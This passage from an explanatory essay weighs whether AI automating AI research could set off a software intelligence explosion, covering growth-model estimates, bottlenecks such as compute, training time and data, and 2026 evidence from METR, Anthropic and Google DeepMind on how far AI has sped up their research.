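But the companies' models grew over the same period, and an experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The number of such experiments a company can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute used to train its largest models. Cheaper chips don't raise this number if training compute grows as fast as research compute. More efficient algorithms don't raise it either, because they make both kinds of compute more productive by the same factor.

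In this version, the estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, more labour without more experiments achieves nothing, and the loop could explode only if human researchers could already have caused an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the evidence for both versions is weak. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the wage data come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second version, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

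### Objections to the formula

A company that automated its research could increase its labour by a factor of thousands or millions. Existing data from factories and AI companies cover much smaller changes in the ratio of labour to machinery, so a value of *ρ* that fits those data may not hold for such a large change.

The field's history is also hard to reconcile with a strongly negative *ρ*. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of roughly 100 million, while research labour at the leading edge has grown by a factor of perhaps 10,000. If the two inputs had equal weight in 2012 and *ρ* was −0.4, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that doubling research compute would speed up progress by less than 2%. Companies would then have little reason to buy more chips for research, yet their researchers keep asking for them.

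This is a good argument against applying the formula to raw compute. It is weaker against the version with large experiments, because the number of such experiments has probably not grown much. Companies have had to buy far more chips just to keep running experiments near the size of their latest models.

Chan and colleagues suggest considering how much a company's progress would slow if it had a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. Presumably it would slow a great deal. It would be a strange coincidence if extra labour had mattered that much up to today's level but hardly mattered beyond it. A sceptic can answer that researchers' constant demand for more compute shows that the capacity to run experiments already limits their progress.

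Better judgement might also let AI researchers learn more from each experiment. They could remove bugs before a run, stop it once the outcome is clear and study the results in more depth. Researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute.

### Work that can't go faster

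Some parts of research may take the same time however good the AI becomes. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computers in 1967, gives the effect on the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on thinking and coding and 20 on waiting for a training run. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times as fast, the project takes 20.8 days, so it is only 4.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would make it only 5 times as fast.

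The same limit applies if people must still do some of the tasks. With 90% of tasks automated and no way to replace one task with more of another, research can go at most 10 times as fast. Tadepalli uses a more flexible version, in which plentiful work on some tasks partly makes up for scarce work on others. The maximum is then

(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

times the output of human researchers alone. Here *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do and *σ* is now the substitution between tasks. If *σ* is 0, this is Amdahl's limit. At Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61, automating 90% of tasks allows a speed-up of about 370 times instead of 10, though only with unlimited AI labour.

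In this model, a software intelligence explosion therefore requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, because the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Each task must also come to need less compute, since the company has to spread the same chips over more work as AI learns new tasks. Full automation is not necessary, because the limit on pace keeps rising as long as the human share of tasks keeps shrinking.

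Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is 1.07, as in the earlier table. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

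### Waiting for the next model

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation of AI has to finish training before it can start work on the next, each cycle of the loop will take at least as long as a training run.

Ord calls the duration of one turn of the loop the generation time, and shows that capability can reach infinity in a finite period only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, a year contains a fixed number of turns, so the total gain that year is finite even if each turn brings a huge but finite gain.

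In the example with three-month doublings, suppose that no doubling can take less than a week, because training and testing take time. The limit begins to matter at about the twentieth doubling, in the 22nd month. After that, efficiency doubles every week, which is still very fast but is ordinary exponential growth and never becomes infinite. Ord also describes growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite, a possibility the standard model leaves out.

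Companies could shorten the wait by using some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. In an example from Forethought, a company whose training becomes 30 times as efficient could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a factor of 10 left for making the model more capable. Companies could also improve the same model repeatedly with shorter rounds of later training, or improve its harness without any training. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion held when their simulation used part of the efficiency gains to speed up training. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far any of these methods can go.

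### Running out of data

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own practice material, but the experiments on self-training showed that this works best when something reliable can check the answers. AI research is well suited to this because a program can run an experiment and measure the result, whereas in biology a model may have to wait for cells to grow.

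*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes the usual optimistic scenario as a sequence. AI first automates its own software research, where results are easy to check and experts are close at hand. It then finds a way to learn from far fewer examples and uses it to master everything else. A shortage of data could interrupt this after the first stage, leaving AI that is superb at AI research but much less capable elsewhere. Davidson, however, thinks data shortages would not stop an intelligence explosion.

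### Innovations that pay only at large scale

All these estimates of *r* attribute past software progress to research effort. But companies were also training ever larger models, and some innovations save more compute in larger models.

Epoch AI's essay on software progress describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who trained small language models with older and newer designs, including the Transformer and the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same accuracy in training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, the scale of much larger models, gives a total efficiency gain of over 20,000-fold from the LSTM to a modern Transformer. Most of that gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data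 it trains on.

If this is right, much of the measured progress came from training bigger models with a few good ideas, and less came from a steady flow of new ideas. With a fixed stock of chips, the gains from larger training runs would stop, so past estimates of *r* would be too high for a software-only loop.

Such innovations are also hard to find with small experiments, because their advantage may only appear in large models. Researchers at AI companies also report the opposite problem, where ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A vast number of AIs doing research, each with a tiny share of the chips, could run into both problems.

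Gundlach and colleagues' own training runs used at most 10¹⁸ operations, though, so the 20,000-fold figure requires extending the trend across five more powers of ten. They also didn't test improvements in data or in later training. Better data may explain a large part of recent progress, and its gains might not depend on scale in the same way. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model trained by distillation to copy a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute used to train that model. But that saving leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and copying an existing model doesn't produce one better than the best so far.

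According to the essay, software seems to have improved faster than earlier studies assumed, which raises *r*, but more of the improvement may have come from scale, which lowers it. The writer now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Davidson's note on research compute gives 10% to 40% for a similar event, so the two forecasts overlap despite disagreement about the mechanism.

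### Experiments that could narrow the range

Most of this dispute rests on a few historical trends in which chips, staff and software all grew together. To separate their effects, a company could randomly give some research teams less compute than others and measure how much their progress slowed. If teams with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, that would suggest limited compute slows research only a little. The company could also train models with old and new algorithms on the same data, then with the same algorithms on old and new data, to see whether algorithms or data matter more.

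Another proposed test measures how the value of each innovation changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues have run a small version of it. Epoch AI suggests repeating such experiments with much more compute and measuring progress in the later stages of training, for which there is little public data. Only an organisation that can afford a leading training run could run these experiments at full scale.

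In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, which suggests that better judgement can replace some compute on small problems. The tasks were too small to show whether this holds for experiments on the largest models.

Better measurement would help even without new experiments. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would allow better estimates of *r*. The companies already hold much of the data that could settle these questions, and Forethought's researchers have discussed the case for making it public.

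## Has AI progress sped up so far?

The growth models describe a future in which AI does all the research. People still do much of it, but AI companies have begun to estimate how much AI already helps. Their estimates range from a twelvefold gain to no significant change, largely because the companies measure different things.

### Three kinds of speed

One measure is output per researcher, or how much work each person does. Another is research speed, or how quickly the whole company makes useful discoveries. A third is the rate of capability growth, or how quickly the company's models get better at tasks.

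Suppose a company has ten researchers, and AI lets each of them set up four experiments a week instead of one. The company's chips can run only 15 experiments a week, so only 5 of the 30 extra ones get run. Suppose also that its models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, 5 from the researchers' discoveries and 5 from larger training runs. If each experiment is as useful as before, discoveries now add 7.5 points and training runs still add 5.

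| | Before | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments each researcher sets up in a week | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Experiments the company completes in a week | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Index points its models gain in a year | 10 | 12.5 | 1.25 times |

The researchers could truthfully report a fourfold gain while an outsider who watched only the models would see a modest one. In a real but smaller example, Google's AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms, sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, but this cut total training time by only about 1%, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. The calculation evidently took up about a twentieth of the training time.

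### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount merged per day was flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer periods.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it ignores the code's quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of error a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have spent four years of someone's time on them, so they probably saved less time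 than that.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code would not mean eight times as much total output, even if every new line were as useful as the old ones. Suppose coding and the rest of the job count equally, and more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. If only the amount of code has changed, a standard economic formula then multiplies the researcher's total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If half of the new lines are padding, the gain is the square root of 4, or 2.

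Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should leave out work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic finds the answer plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

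Later estimates were higher still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on informal polls in which staff estimated that Anthropic's best unreleased model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reported that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR regarded the answers as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was because staff had put little effort into answering and because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by as much.

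A randomised trial by METR gives reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself is out of date. The programmers' misjudgement of AI's effect on their speed is harder to dismiss, and Anthropic cites METR's work as a reason to discount its own poll.

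Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested a rough way to convert such gains into research speed:

research speed = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same chips, a true fourfold gain would make research about 2.1 times as fast. Yet Anthropic said in April that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. The true gain might have been below about 3.5, where the formula gives a doubling. Chips might also matter more than the formula assumes, or faster research might not yet have led to better models. For October's twelvefold estimate, the formula gives a research speedup of nearly fourfold, well above anything METR found in the models themselves.

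### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR's best-known measure of capability is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic, this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which is about 1.75 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

The trend depends on which models are compared. Anthropic's examples are Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024; Claude Sonnet 3.7, which managed tasks of about 90 minutes a year later; and Claude Opus 4.6, which managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. On these three alone, task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so progress seems to have slowed. The measure is also close to its upper limit. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours,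 which is near the longest METR could measure without writing new tasks.

If the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold every year, as the Epoch AI newsletter's estimate suggests, progress is very fast but its pace is constant.

METR measured the pace of progress at Anthropic using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. It plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October 2026. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the METR report, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years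 before it.

METR's overall judgement was a little more cautious. It thinks Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Part of the speed-up may therefore be specific to Anthropic.

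The estimated speed-up also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at about 1.7, and METR attributes its own higher figure to the newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with access only to public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise hadn't changed.

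METR listed some problems with its own measure. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later progress look fast. A company can also tune its models towards the benchmarks it watches most closely.

One year of scores, with a confidence interval as wide as METR's, isn't enough to tell a one-off speedup from a compounding one. If AI gave Anthropic a one-off boost in late 2025, its models would improve at twice the old rate from then on. In a compounding loop, the pace would keep increasing.

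### Why a faster trend doesn't reveal its cause

AI companies have changed in many ways at once, including how fast their revenue grows. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. More revenue pays for more chips and staff, either of which could make models improve faster even if AI did none of the research.

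More computing power can explain a faster pace, however, only if compute has been growing faster than it used to. Suppose a company quadruples its training compute every year and its models gain 10 points a year. If compute quadruples again and the models gain 19 points, something else must have changed. If compute instead grew 16-fold that year, which is two quadruplings, it could account for the whole gain.

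METR checked internal figures from Anthropic and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that none of these explains why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

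On a simple reading, this means that a company progressing at twice its old pace would progress at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. The difference between the total speedup and AI's contribution could matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. If only AI's contribution counts, a factor of 1.7 is below the threshold.

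Those who have seen the evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. The company reported in August that it had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has crossed it, based on her reading of the later assessment.

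Outsiders can do little to check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that researchers on both sides are unsure how to interpret that evidence. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the claim that matters most to recursive self-improvement. McCandlish said that AI is speeding up the research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

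There is no comparison group either, since no leading company develops its models without AI. The causes also affect one another. Revenue from a better model buys chips that help train the next one, so some of AI's effect on progress would be counted as spending.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind concludes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its flagship model, that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI has automated some parts of it.

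An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that Google questioned 12 senior leaders and specialists and tracked Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index has risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

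"No significant acceleration" therefore means the company can't tell the rise from chance and hasn't ruled out an acceleration. An increase of 30% would be close to the factor of 1.4 that METR found when it included other companies' models, and just inside METR's wider range for Anthropic. Any speed-up that began in late 2025 would also have raised the pace before April, making the later change look smaller.

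AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still guide or contribute to most code changes. Agents handled only 11.9% of changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. People also remained essential in choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

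Google's leaders sounded more excited. When the company released Argon, its co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, went further in a Financial Times interview on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes this approach as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next models.

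Both accounts could be true. Suppose research has become harder, so that people working alone would now raise the index by only 0.06 points a month instead of 0.09. If AI adds the other 0.03, it supplies a third of all progress, which is a major factor, yet the index rises no faster than before. The accounts also cover different periods, since the code figures in the safety report run only to September, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking after the release of Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November. New models appear every few weeks, so much could have changed in those two months, though more frequent releases don't by themselves mean that capability is rising faster.

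The accounts of Argon are harder to reconcile. The safety report attributes Argon's unusually high score to computing power and investment. In *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026), Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement for the recent leap in capabilities, and the article lists Argon among the recent releases. As *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) notes, the interview did not quantify self-improvement's contribution, so there is no figure to compare with the index.

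Executives also have a commercial reason to stress self-improvement. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it "a key component of the AI investment thesis" and admitted that today's revenues can't sustain the spending on AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026. The safety report deserves more weight than the interview because it rests on measurements, though they are too noisy to settle whether progress has sped up.

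### When might AI take over the research?

The doubling at Anthropic surprised several forecasters. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Many people then moved their forecasts earlier.

AI progress is often compared with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Mowshowitz thinks METR's result puts the real world several months ahead of that schedule, and that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. Benjamin Todd gets a similar answer by extrapolating Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude does. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully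 automating it by the end of that year.

Such extrapolations assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work already done. At Anthropic, the remaining work includes choosing which problems to study, and there is almost no evidence that AI does this well. If agents take over the easier tasks first, their share of the work could rise quickly and then level off well short of 100%.

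Company insiders give similar dates. In an October 2026 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind predicted that full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. They thought it could come sooner if governments did not intervene. These specialists know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but their companies' value depends partly on such predictions.

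Other dates are later. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, told Axios in May 2026 that 2030 was still the central estimate for AGI, but that 2029 was now possible. These dates don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. AI could automate most research at one company before it matches people at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's date is a goal, which the company may miss or beat.

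Forecasts of the pace after automation differ even more, from ten years of progress within one year to a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. The doubling at Anthropic doesn't show which is right, because it happened while the company was adding chips and people were directing the research. The forecasts of a software explosion are about progress without added chips or human direction.

Anthropic describes a possible future in which progress stalls, either because its exponential trends turn out to be S-curves or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely, since none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet. METR likewise saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it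 received more detailed information.
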